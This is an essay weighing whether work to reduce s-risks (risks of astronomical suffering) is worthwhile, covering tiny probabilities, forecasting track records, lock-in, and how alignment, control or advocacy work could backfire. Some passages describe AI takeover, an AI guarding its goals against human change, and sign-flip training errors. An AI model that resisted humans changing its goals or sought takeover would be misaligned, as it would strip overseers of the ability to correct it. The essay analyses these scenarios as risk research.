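Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton (2019), would avoid Pascal's mugger by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Monton's best argument is that people live only once. The usual defence of maximising expected value is that wins and losses average out over many gambles, but they don't for someone who almost never wins. A person who took a hundred gambles at one in a billion would have about a one-in-ten-million chance of winning even once, so they would almost certainly give up every smaller good and get nothing in return.

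Hayden Wilkinson defended the opposite view, known as fanaticism, in 2022. According to fanaticism, however small a probability is, some prize is large enough that gambling on it is better than a certain but modest good. The best argument for it is a series of trades. Suppose you can either save a million people from a year of agony for certain or take a 99% chance of saving ten million. Most people would take the gamble, and they would probably accept another 1% cut in the probability for another tenfold increase in the number saved. After about 2,060 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is one in a billion.

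Someone who prefers the original certainty to the final gamble must either reject at least one of the trades or accept that each option can be better than the one before it while the last is worse than the first. Rejecting a trade means that, at some probability, no increase in the number of people saved, however large, can make up for a 1% cut in that probability. This is hard to believe, especially if the probability was already small.

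Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this refusal timidity and the opposite policy recklessness, and they find serious problems with both. Reckless theories conflict with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and they rank an arbitrarily small chance of an infinite payoff above any certain finite payoff. This is awkward for anyone who would defend s-risk work no matter how low the probability. An eternal hell would involve infinite suffering, so a reckless person should care more about the smallest chance of preventing one than about preventing any finite s-risk.

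People who ignore tiny probabilities have to decide where to draw the line. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, while Monton chose about one in two quadrillion. They also have to decide what counts as a single possibility. If an s-risk with a 1% probability could happen in a hundred million equally likely ways, each has a probability of one in ten billion. Someone who dismissed each of them separately would ignore the whole 1%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this problem partition sensitivity. It is a serious problem for a simple threshold because anyone can divide a danger more finely by describing it in more detail.

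### One per cent or one in a billion

The probability that an s-risk happens is much larger than the probability that one person's work prevents it. Suppose doubling a field of 50 people would remove 0.24% of the danger (the pessimistic figure from the box model) and that 10^25 beings would suffer, as in Althaus and Gloor's example.

| | S-risk at 1% | S-risk at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 50 more people prevent it | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 420 billion |
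| Each person's share of that chance | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 21 trillion |
| Expected number of beings spared per person | 5 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^11 |

At 1%, the case doesn't depend on fanaticism. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million, and one in two million is not far below that. The risk of dying on a car journey of about a hundred miles is roughly this size, and nobody thinks it irrational to wear a seat belt. Buffon's threshold would rule out the work if each researcher applied it to their own share, but it would also rule out wearing a seat belt. A critic who accepts 1% therefore has to show that researchers can't foresee what would help, can't tell help from harm, or can't learn from their mistakes.

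At one in a billion, the case depends almost entirely on the number of victims. The expected benefit is still 500 billion beings spared per person, so someone who maximises expected value without reservation would still do the work. Even Monton's threshold is too low to rule it out. But nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion here, and some philosophers would refuse to give a single number. A one in 21 trillion chance that the work causes an equally large disaster would cancel the expected benefit. When the probability of success is as low as one in a billion, donors who know of a project with well-measured results have good reason to prefer it.

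## Whether the distant future can be predicted or steered

Someone who accepts that an s-risk has a 1% probability still has to find something to do today that would lower that probability. According to the prediction claim, nobody can, because the events are too far off. Gloor concedes much of this. An s-risk would probably come well after the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the world. To prevent one, people would have to foresee what happens after an unprecedented change and find something they can do now that would reliably affect it. Gloor thinks this is so far beyond what studies of skilled forecasters have found possible that there is very little reason to assume it will work.

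### Forecasts over years and decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run the best-known studies of political forecasting. In a project that began in the 1980s, he asked experts to forecast elections, economic growth, defence spending and similar matters, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that accuracy fell towards chance but did not reach it. The longer-range forecasts were worse than the short-range ones, but the gap was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed when he first heard the result.

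Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project mostly asked about events one to six months away. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% roughly as often as if they had guessed at random. Superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods, but the project didn't test that.

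In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, once the last outcomes were known in 2022. The forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

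The error score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average error | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average error | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Error added by each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |
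| Share of events that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, and the average error on 25-year border forecasts was about 0.15. Giving every possible border change a 23% chance would have produced an error of about 0.17. Nobody in 1997 could have known to use 23%, but the forecasters still did only slightly better than a rule that ignored every difference between countries.

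So people can predict some things 25 years ahead, and expertise can help. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a chance, and admit they asked easy questions in a placid period of history. Their samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For the nuclear questions, forecasters could also use a list of suspect countries and the history of earlier weapons programmes, neither of which has an equivalent for s-risks.

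In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists got the better score, but they would have got the worse one if someone had. Until a rare disaster happens, whoever called it least likely gets the best score, so the scores are weak evidence about who judged the risk correctly.

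### What past futurists got right

Muehlhauser also looked for older collections of forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and he learned little from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline for judging whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make. He commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, which ran into some of the same problems.

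Karnofsky was more encouraged. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) discusses predictions by three science-fiction writers, often looking 50 or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov got about half his predictions right, including some that were far from obvious. Arthur C. Clarke had a similar success rate with less impressive predictions, and Robert Heinlein's rate was closer to 35%. Karnofsky adds that these writers put much less work into their predictions than people now put into forecasts about AI.

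In *Futurist predictions*, Luu sampled Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. According to the summary *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu judged their record of predictions quite bad overall and counted it as evidence against the long-range predictions that people now use to choose which problems to work on.

The two samples differ, and a success rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The kind of prediction may matter more. *Futurism's Track Record* reports one person's impression from reading many old predictions, not a systematic count. The impression was that futurists were fairly good at judging which technologies were feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. If this is right, researchers will find it easier to foresee digital minds than how people will treat them, and s-risks depend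 on both.

### The persuasion tournament

The 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction caused by AI come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, both experts and superforecasters, answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some covering the next few years and others running to 2100. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

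The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and experts 24.6%. The Olympiad result surprised them most. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Participants overestimated progress in green technology. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air in 2024 were 30 to 60 times too high.

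Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The organisers found no significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy so far and their estimates of the risks by 2100. We therefore can't use the two groups' forecasting records to settle the disagreement between 3% and 0.38%, as the organisers would have liked to do.

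AI systems may now match superforecasters at some kinds of forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on a benchmark of questions about real events. But *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. Success on those questions is little evidence that a system can forecast the next century.

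### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Most of these studies measure whether people can predict what will happen, but someone who wants to prevent an s-risk needs to know what difference an action would make. Astronomers can predict that the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, but they can do nothing about it. The council below the lake wall, by contrast, could protect people from a failure it couldn't predict.

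A poor forecasting record therefore doesn't prove that nobody can steer the future, but it is a bad sign. People who can't predict which countries will split up will probably struggle to predict which ones would split up because of a particular policy. They will also find it harder to check their answers, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy.

Tarsney argues in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that if we can't improve the far future, the reason is almost certainly a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of power. (Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.) He imagines someone with ordinary abilities who knows the exact chance of every consequence of every action. This person could write a book of instructions for the world's most influential people, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions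 to convince them to follow it.

It is easy to produce a lasting effect, but hard to find one that also matters. For example, someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years.

### How long a difference lasts

Tarsney's model deals with how quickly the effects of an action fade. Suppose an action makes the world better by v a year, and unrelated events that would erase the difference happen at a rate of r a year. Such an event might undo the improvement. It might also bring about the same improvement in a world where nobody had acted, which erases the difference just as thoroughly. The chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt), so the expected total is:

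∫ v e^(−rt) dt = v/r

If r is 1%, the total is 100v, and the difference has an even chance of lasting 69 years. If r is 0.01%, the total is 10,000v, and the difference has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million, in an example about extinction rather than s-risks. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing extinction would raise the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years by a small amount, p, and he counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

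To estimate p, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if it spent all its working hours on the problem for a thousand years. That is about 10^16 hours, of which $1 million buys 20,000. So p is 0.01 × 2 × 10^−12, or 2 × 10^−14. He thinks this is almost certainly far too low, and chose it to be unfavorable to longtermism.

Suppose people never settle other star systems and Earth continues to support about 6 billion years of healthy life annually. Then v is 6 billion × p, or 0.00012 years of healthy life. For v/r to exceed 10,000, r has to be below about 0.000000012, or fewer than one erasing event every 83 million years, and few people would expect a single planet to be that stable.

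Space settlement makes the condition much easier to meet, because the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so over much of the range, cutting r tenfold makes the research about 10,000 times more valuable. If settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the research beats the health programmes when r is below 0.000135 a year, which is one erasing event every 7,400 years.

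Nobody knows r, but uncertainty about it strengthens the case for the research. In the simple version, suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%. The expected total is 0.9 × 100v + 0.1 × 10,000v, or 1,090v, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the 0.01% value. Tarsney gets a similar result with the full model. The research is about 47 times better than the health programmes even if there is only a one in a thousand chance of space settlement and, given settlement, a one in a thousand chance that r is as low as one in a million.

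He concludes that the difficulty of prediction is serious but "not fatal to the longtermist thesis". But on some reasonable assumptions, the case for longtermism relies on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs, so people who refuse to act on such probabilities can still reject it. More generous inputs remove much of this problem. If $1 million cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, and the solar system one day supports 100 times as much wellbeing as Earth does now, the research is the better option even if no one settles other stars, as long as r is below 0.6%.

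Not all of this carries over to s-risks. Extinction is hard to reverse, but Tarsney warns that people may fairly easily undo changes to values and institutions, or may make them later anyway. Some s-risk work aims at such changes, for example by promoting norms against risking large-scale suffering, so its r may well be higher.

Gloor's worry is also mostly about p, the chance that work done today changes anything important in the first place, and Tarsney's model takes p as an input. Tarsney thinks his value for p is very safe, but he allows that someone could argue for a lower one if the world is so chaotic that nobody can predict an action's effects even decades ahead. A critic who believes this can accept all of Tarsney's equations and still think s-risk work is hopeless.

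### Aiming at a lock-in

One standard reply is that researchers don't need to predict events thousands of years ahead, because the world may soon enter a lock-in, a state that lasts for a very long time. If so, they only need to foresee which state the world will enter and what makes one state more likely than another. In Tarsney's model, r is very low once the lock-in has happened.

As presented in DiGiovanni's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, this reply depends on four conditions: a lock-in is close, the possible locked-in states differ in how likely they are to lead to s-risks, researchers can tell which state is safer, and they can do something to make that state more likely.

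If each of these four conditions had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be one in 16. That is a large discount, but a fall in r from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the value of a difference by 100, so a lock-in could still be the better target. This calculation assumes that researchers who pick the wrong state only waste their time, but they might help to lock in the worse one.

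Telling the states apart is probably the hardest condition to meet, and according to the guide it might be highly challenging. For example, a permanent world government might prevent wars in which one power threatens to torment another's people, or it might make indifference to digital minds permanent. Neither Tetlock's studies nor the tournament tested anyone on a comparison like this.

The guide also mentions gradual convergence. If competition eventually pushes every civilisation towards the same state, steering the world into a different one only delays that outcome. An apparent lock-in would then be temporary, and r would be higher than it seemed.

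The guide cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers as evidence that a lock-in involving AI could be close. The researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2059. That date may well be too late, since the tournament's participants badly underestimated AI progress in forecasts made the same year. An earlier lock-in would be closer to the range where forecasters have shown some skill, but it would leave less time to prepare. The tournament's errors also show that experts can misjudge AI even three years ahead.

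People who doubt that anyone can foresee a lock-in can instead try to put future generations, who will know more about the dangers, in a better position to prevent s-risks. This needs much less forecasting, but it fails if a bad lock-in comes first, and someone still has to work out what would help those generations.

### The goals of powerful agents

Gloor's own answer is that an agent keeps pursuing its goals as circumstances change, so its goals can be a guide to the future when little else is. Someone who releases a homing pigeon can't predict its route, but has a good idea of where it will end up. If AI systems come to hold much of the world's power, people who influence those systems' goals could have a lasting effect on a future they can't otherwise describe.

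The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide explains why such goals might last. An AI that judges plans by its current goals will usually reject a plan that would change them, because its later self would then work towards something else. It will therefore tend to protect its goals and pass them on to its successors if it can. The first AI that can defeat its rivals and stop humans from changing its goals could cause a lock-in.

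Work on AI design can reduce s-risks even if it doesn't give an AI perfect goals. Gloor suggests narrower aims, such as preventing malevolent tendencies or designing an AI so that a mistake in its goals can't make it pursue the worst possible outcomes. People who expect humans to lose control of AI could still pursue these aims, because some uncontrolled systems would be far more dangerous than others.

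The argument depends on powerful AI systems having stable goals of their own. If their behaviour depends mostly on instructions, the goals that matter are those of the people instructing them, who change their minds and die. Even a system with clear goals might fail to pass them on, because it can't control what its successors learn or because less scrupulous rivals outcompete it. Any of these would raise r again.

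Developers also need to be able to create a disposition in a system and check that it is there. Gloor accepts that it may be too early to do this for systems whose design nobody knows yet. He compares the problem with early work on AI alignment, which was hard to do usefully before it became clear that deep learning might lead fairly directly to human-level AI. He expects s-risk work to become tractable, if it isn't already, once people know more about what transformative AI will look like. This supports watching for opportunities more strongly than it supports putting many people to work on the problem now.

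Goals are also a better guide to some s-risks than to others. If the danger is an AI that wants revenge, developers can remove the cause by preventing that goal. Suffering that arises as a by-product is harder to prevent in this way, because it can result from a harmless goal. Someone who knew only that meat buyers wanted cheap food could not have predicted factory farms. To prevent such suffering, developers would have to give an AI a lasting aversion to causing suffering, and the AI would have to recognise which of the minds it creates can suffer.

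## How work meant to reduce s-risks can increase them

Developers might make an AI averse to causing suffering so that it doesn't do so as a by-product of pursuing other goals. Such an AI has to contain some description of suffering. If an error in training reversed the aversion, the AI would use that description to cause suffering deliberately.

Misjudging the sign of an action's effect, meaning whether it helps or harms overall, is worse than misjudging its size. Suppose a project has a probability q of preventing an amount of suffering S, and otherwise adds the same amount. Its expected benefit is (2q − 1)S. If q is 0.9, the expected benefit is 0.8S, and someone who overestimated S tenfold is still right to prefer the project to doing nothing. If q is 0.5, the expected benefit is zero however large S is. If q is 0.45, the project does harm in expectation, and a larger S increases that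 harm. An astronomical S is therefore a reason to act only if q is above one half.

### Two conditions for a robust intervention

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, a short memo for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust if the argument that it does more good than harm doesn't depend on things that are unusually hard to estimate. DiGiovanni credits Anni Leskelä with the framework, which has two conditions.

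Every intervention aims to change some variable, such as the chance that people lose control of AI. An intervention has *outcome robustness* if changing this variable in the chosen direction would make the world better overall. It has *implementation robustness* if it moves the variable in that direction without moving other variables in ways that might outweigh the benefit. Draining the mountain lake has outcome robustness, because a lower water level is clearly safer for the town below, but it lacks implementation robustness, because draining may make the banks collapse.

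In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) uses openly invented numbers to show how easily the estimated value of work on AI control can change from positive to negative. Such work tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. In the example, it cuts the chance of a permanent takeover by rogue AI by two percentage points, and half of that probability goes to futures run by fairly benevolent people. If a rogue future has a value of 0.7 and a benevolent one a value of 2, the work raises expected value by 0.0058 overall. If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the work lowers expected value by 0.0122.

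Side effects can also make this work increase s-risks. In another version of the example, control work cuts the chance of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points. The work does good if all of that probability shifts to benevolent futures, but harm if four-fifths of it shifts to other bad outcomes, such as a war with new weapons. These numbers are invented, so we can conclude only that such a reversal is possible. To judge whether one is likely, we have to look at particular interventions.

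### AI alignment and near misses

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The beginner's guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives good reasons to expect this research to prevent some s-risks. An uncontrolled AI might run vast numbers of computations that involve suffering to carry out its plans, and it might be more likely to start a destructive conflict.

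Successful alignment could still lead to an s-risk. People might use an obedient AI to spread sentient life through space while doing little about the suffering of that life. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make today's neglect of suffering permanent.

Partly succeeding at giving an AI human values may be even more dangerous. An AI that wants only paperclips has no interest in minds for their own sake, but one with goals close to human ones cares about what minds experience. A small mistake in its goals, called a near miss, can then make it value the wrong experiences.

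Tomasik gives two simplified examples on the website Reducing Suffering. In one, an AI contains an exact formula V for human values, and an error changes "maximise V" into "maximise −V". The AI then fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people would hate most. In the other, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates enormous numbers of minds with severe mental illness. Tomasik considers the second example a little more realistic, though the suffering in it would be far less concentrated.

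Small errors sometimes produce the opposite of what someone intended. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. One of them replied that it was "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. A gibberish reply would have done no harm. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce them instead.

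Tomasik also roughly calculates how much an unlikely sign error could matter. If the future, left alone, would contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering, an AI built to minimise suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while one with the goal reversed would produce a million times as much. So if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, giving the AI this goal does more harm than good in expectation.

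This calculation has the same weakness as Pascal's mugging. Tomasik calls it simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does harm overall. He suspects such concern is quite positive among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

Alignment research may raise or lower the risk of a near miss, depending on how far the research has progressed. The risk would be close to zero with no alignment research, because the goals of AI systems would have nothing to do with human values, and zero with perfect alignment. It peaks somewhere in between, so more research raises the risk before the peak and lowers it afterwards. Nobody knows whether we have passed the peak.

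Stopping alignment research would be a poor way for altruists to avoid the peak, because AI companies would still want their products to do what customers ask. Stopping might also increase other s-risks. A near-miss AI might at least avoid creating the worst suffering, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid it if creating it helped it make paperclips.

Safety work could also make AI companies complacent and so increase the risk of losing control, as DiGiovanni points out. The Center's guide concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks. For someone worried about near misses, research on avoiding them is a better choice than doing either more or less alignment research in general.

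### Hyperexistential separation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed one such safeguard in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He calls a risk hyperexistential if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be very different from any design that would cause such an outcome, so that no simple mistake can turn one into the other. An AI built to maximise V violates this principle, because only a minus sign separates it from an AI that maximises −V. It may also be easier to extort, since its values show which threat against it would be most effective.

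Designers could add a decoy by making the AI treat some harmless event, such as a particular string of characters on a piece of paper, as the worst possible outcome. If the AI's goals were reversed, it would then cover the universe in such paper instead of creating suffering. Yudkowsky explains that this fails because the AI could work out that the event is a danger only because its own goals single it out, so it would leave the decoy out of any successor it built. The AI might keep a decoy event that would sometimes happen anyway, but designers would have to weight it carefully so that the AI didn't neglect everything else to prevent it.

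Yudkowsky prefers a limited AI that carries out specific tasks and avoids every side effect that its operators haven't approved. Such an AI doesn't need a full account of human values, so the people who label its training examples can give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing its goals could still be disastrous, but wouldn't direct it towards anything worse than death.

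It is easier to keep an AI's design far from those that would cause torment than from those that would cause extinction. The design of any AI powerful enough to save the world is probably close to one that would destroy it. Far fewer designs would lead an AI to deliberately produce fates worse than death, so designers can hope to stay far from all of them.

The safeguard has drawbacks. One reader of the entry noted that an AI that can't distinguish death from something worse will treat the two as equal if it ever has to choose between them. Another reader found it hard to see how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since learning a preference means comparing two things. This worry is more pressing for language models, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of torture. Designers would have to keep this knowledge out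 of a model's goals, which is much harder to check than whether a design contains it at all.

Separation also conflicts with giving an AI an aversion to suffering. If an AI has no concept of torment, a reversed sign can't make it a torturer, but the AI also can't notice when the simulations it runs are in pain, so designers may have to accept one of these dangers.

### Advocacy for digital minds

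Campaigns for the welfare of digital minds aim to make people care about minds very unlike their own. If people cared about digital minds before large numbers of them existed, they might refuse to create a digital version of factory farming.

The campaign might not increase concern, though, because it could provoke others to campaign against it. It could also increase concern in a form its organisers would regret. Reducing Suffering describes a Buddhist tradition of setting captive animals free. Some organisations now order birds in bulk from dealers to release, and hunters wait to catch the birds again. The hunters trap these birds only because the buyers care about animals.

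Even real concern for digital minds might not reduce suffering, because people who think digital lives are valuable may create far more of them. For example, an indifferent civilisation might create ten billion digital minds, 20% of which suffer badly. A caring civilisation might get the share down to 1% but create a trillion minds, believing that most will have good lives. Ten billion minds would then suffer badly, compared with two billion in the indifferent civilisation. Wider concern could also make a near miss worse, because an AI with a flawed idea of happiness would have more kinds of minds to create and get wrong.

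DiGiovanni notes that a campaign to build sympathy for AI systems could also make it easier for systems with bad goals to take over, because people might be reluctant to restrict them. But such systems might also cooperate more with people who treat them well. Whether the campaign does good overall depends on how strong each effect is, and nobody has evidence that would settle this.

Campaigners can avoid some of these problems by choosing their demands carefully. The message that digital lives are precious might give people a reason to create more of them, but a rule against creating minds that might suffer would not. Such a rule could still fail if nobody can tell which systems can suffer.

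### Keeping malevolent people out of power

We can see that a sadist with absolute power is dangerous without a theory of digital consciousness. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann discuss people who score very high on at least some of four overlapping traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends). They cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and worry that a similar ruler with advanced AI could hold power permanently. They think keeping such people out of power is good on almost any moral view.

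The evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. Althaus and Baumann describe the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as great-power war, as fairly weak. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. A leader's personality may also matter less than the movement behind the leader. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. If a fanatical movement would have found another leader anyway, removing one malevolent person would have prevented less harm.

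But these doubts are mostly about how much suffering the work would prevent. It is hard to think of realistic circumstances in which putting sadists in charge reduces suffering, so the aim of keeping them out of power is plausibly outcome-robust. Doubts about whether the work could increase suffering arise mainly over the means.

Althaus and Baumann's main proposal is a test for malevolence that clever people can't cheat, perhaps one using brain scans to detect pleasure at others' pain. Even an accurate test would wrongly flag many people. *What is malevolence?*, a later survey of the subject, estimates that at least 2% of people meet the criteria for psychopathy. If 1,000 typical people took a test that was right 95% of the time, it would flag 19 of the 20 psychopaths and 49 other people, so almost three-quarters of those flagged would not be psychopaths.

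A smaller share of the people who fail the test would be innocent if malevolence is more common among those who seek power. There is some evidence that it is. In one study, candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point scale of dark traits. If 10% of the people tested were malevolent, about a third of those who failed would be innocent. But a government could still use the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths, and a general who seizes power in a coup won't agree to take it.

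Genetic selection could backfire more badly. If parents come to select embryos for personality, Althaus and Baumann would like them to avoid the most extreme scores for malevolent traits. But they warn that a regime could label rebelliousness an antisocial tendency and select against it, making totalitarian rule easier to maintain. They think it would be premature to campaign publicly for selection against malevolent traits.

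Other proposals carry less risk, such as thorough background checks for powerful positions, protection for whistleblowers, and careful screening of the people whose feedback shapes powerful AI systems. Many political safeguards, such as the separation of powers, already exist and have plenty of supporters. *What is malevolence?* still lists which interventions work best as an open question. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* gives the problem the same "sometimes recommended" rating as s-risks.

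### Reducing shared risk factors

A malevolent ruler could make many s-risks more likely. Baumann calls such a condition a risk factor, by analogy with medicine. Other candidates are political polarisation, reckless races to build AI, and a widespread willingness to cause suffering. A doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without knowing which disease the patient would otherwise get. Similarly, work on risk factors might help prevent even s-risks that nobody has imagined.

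Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, recommends keeping many risk factors within fairly safe bounds rather than trying to eliminate any one of them. The main argument is that risk factors compound, so the worst outcomes are most likely when several are high at once.

If an s-risk requires a cruel ruler, a technology for creating minds, and the absence of any rival able to intervene, and each has an independent probability of 20%, the chance of all three is 0.8%. Halving each probability cuts the total to 0.1%, but so does halving one of them three times and leaving the others alone. Compounding alone therefore doesn't justify spreading effort widely. Vinding's approach also depends on the first halving of each factor being easier than the third, which is plausible because people can usually make the easiest improvements first.

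The evidence for compounding comes mostly from the medical analogy and from ordinary politics. *What is malevolence?* cites research suggesting that turbulent times favour ruthless leaders, who may then deepen polarisation. If so, risk factors will occur together more often than by chance. Famous atrocities are weaker evidence, because historians pay more attention to countries where instability, fanaticism and a cruel leader led to mass murder than to countries where the same combination caused little harm. Nobody has data on how these factors would interact at the scale of an s-risk.

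Teo Ajantaival, who also writes about reducing suffering, suggests turning risk factors into positive proxies, which are constructive goals that stand in for reducing s-risks. For example, people might promote international cooperation rather than only oppose conflict. He thinks such goals are more motivating, easier to measure and more attractive to people who don't prioritise s-risks.

Proxies such as cooperation help with one part of implementation robustness, because people can check whether they have increased. But people can't tell from the proxy alone whether more cooperation reduces s-risks, or what else changed as it increased. Ajantaival's list also includes greater concern for suffering, which could backfire in the same ways as campaigns for digital minds. He warns against pursuing any proxy so hard that people forget the real goal.

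### Does broad work backfire more often?

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, targeted projects are generally less likely to backfire than broad ones, because researchers can restrict themselves to a few factors they understand fairly well. A targeted project might look for design features that make AI systems prone to conflict, while a broad one might try to make political institutions more stable. But targeted projects rely more on a detailed account of how an s-risk would happen. If that account leaves out something crucial, researchers will probably overestimate how much good they are doing.

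A project that affects more variables has less certain results, but not necessarily worse ones on average. For example, a targeted project might have a benefit of 2 and one side effect that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, while a broad project has a benefit of 4 and 25 independent side effects of that kind. The targeted project always does good, while the broad one does harm about 21% of the time but has twice the expected benefit.

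The objection to broad work is strongest if unforeseen side effects tend to be harmful, or if we have no good reason to assume that they average out, as DiGiovanni argues much more generally. Targeted work has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Center has studied how promoting its own bargaining proposals for AI systems might undermine those proposals.

### When to intervene

Some doubts about whether an intervention would reduce or increase s-risks may shrink as people learn more about advanced AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a research programme called strategic readiness, which studies when and how to intervene on s-risks without making them worse. For 2026, the Center planned to identify the conditions under which it could safely implement its main projects, one on malicious behaviour in language models and one on bargaining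 between AI systems. It also planned to study how these projects might backfire and which real-world developments would show that it was time to act. It hoped to hire one researcher for this work.

Waiting makes most sense when the missing information is likely to arrive before a lock-in makes it too late to act. For example, people who can't tell whether alignment research is past the near-miss peak may be able to tell once they understand how advanced systems acquire goals.

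Much of the Center's research on readiness is not public. DiGiovanni's memo, published in November 2025, summarises part of it with two definitions, a diagram and an example of how each condition can fail. It doesn't identify an intervention that meets both conditions or list the signals to wait for. The Center may have good reasons to keep detailed backfire scenarios private, but outsiders can't check whether it has worked out if any particular intervention would reduce or increase s-risks overall. Donors who fund its projects because of this research have to trust the Center's judgement.

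## The argument that nobody can tell which actions help overall

DiGiovanni, who wrote both the memo on robustness and the Center's beginner's guide to s-risks, doubts that anyone's judgement is good enough for this task. In a 2025 series of essays, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, DiGiovanni argues more broadly that nobody currently has good grounds for thinking that any action has better overall consequences than any other. Philosophers call this condition cluelessness.

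If DiGiovanni is right, the direction claim applies to work on s-risks and equally to every other cause that people choose by adding up the consequences for everyone affected. Bed nets save children from malaria, but they also change how many people there will be, how much meat those people eat and how fast their economies grow. Nobody knows the total effect over thousands of years. So a critic can't use the argument to show that money now spent on s-risks would do more good elsewhere.

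### Three premises

The argument starts from unawareness, which means that people have never thought of some possible consequences of their actions and have thought of others only vaguely. Someone who rolls a die doesn't know which number will come up but can list the six results and say what each would be worth, whereas someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds can't make such a list. Even one outcome, such as "AI systems gain legal rights", describes an enormous number of futures, some far worse than others.

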